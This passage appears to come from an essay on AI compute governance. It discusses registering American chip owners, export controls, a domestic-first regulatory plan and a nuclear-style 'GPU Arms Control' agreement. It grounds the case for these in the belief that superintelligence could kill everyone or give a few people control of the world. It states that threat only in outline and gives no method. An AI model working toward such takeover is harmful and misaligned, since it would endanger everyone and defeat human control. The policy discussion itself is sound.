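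The case for registering American owners comes mainly from the belief that superintelligence could kill everyone or give a few people control of the world. That belief does not depend on whether BIS restricts sales to China, and some people have used it to argue for domestic rules. Larsen lists "Domestic-first Plan A" as a serious alternative. Under this plan, the United States would regulate its own companies before seeking a treaty, and Kokotajlo now favours starting that way. Larsen also wants someone to work out a version of "GPU Arms Control", in which countries would agree to limit how many chips they own or buy, much as they once limited nuclear weapons.

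Export controls could therefore make registration cheaper and more familiar, even if they aren't the reason anyone adopts it. Alexander says nobody expects Plan A to pass soon, and in the story it stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become obvious. If that happens, frightened governments might act even without a chip-tracking system. With one in place, they could act faster but would have less time to decide how to limit their own powers.
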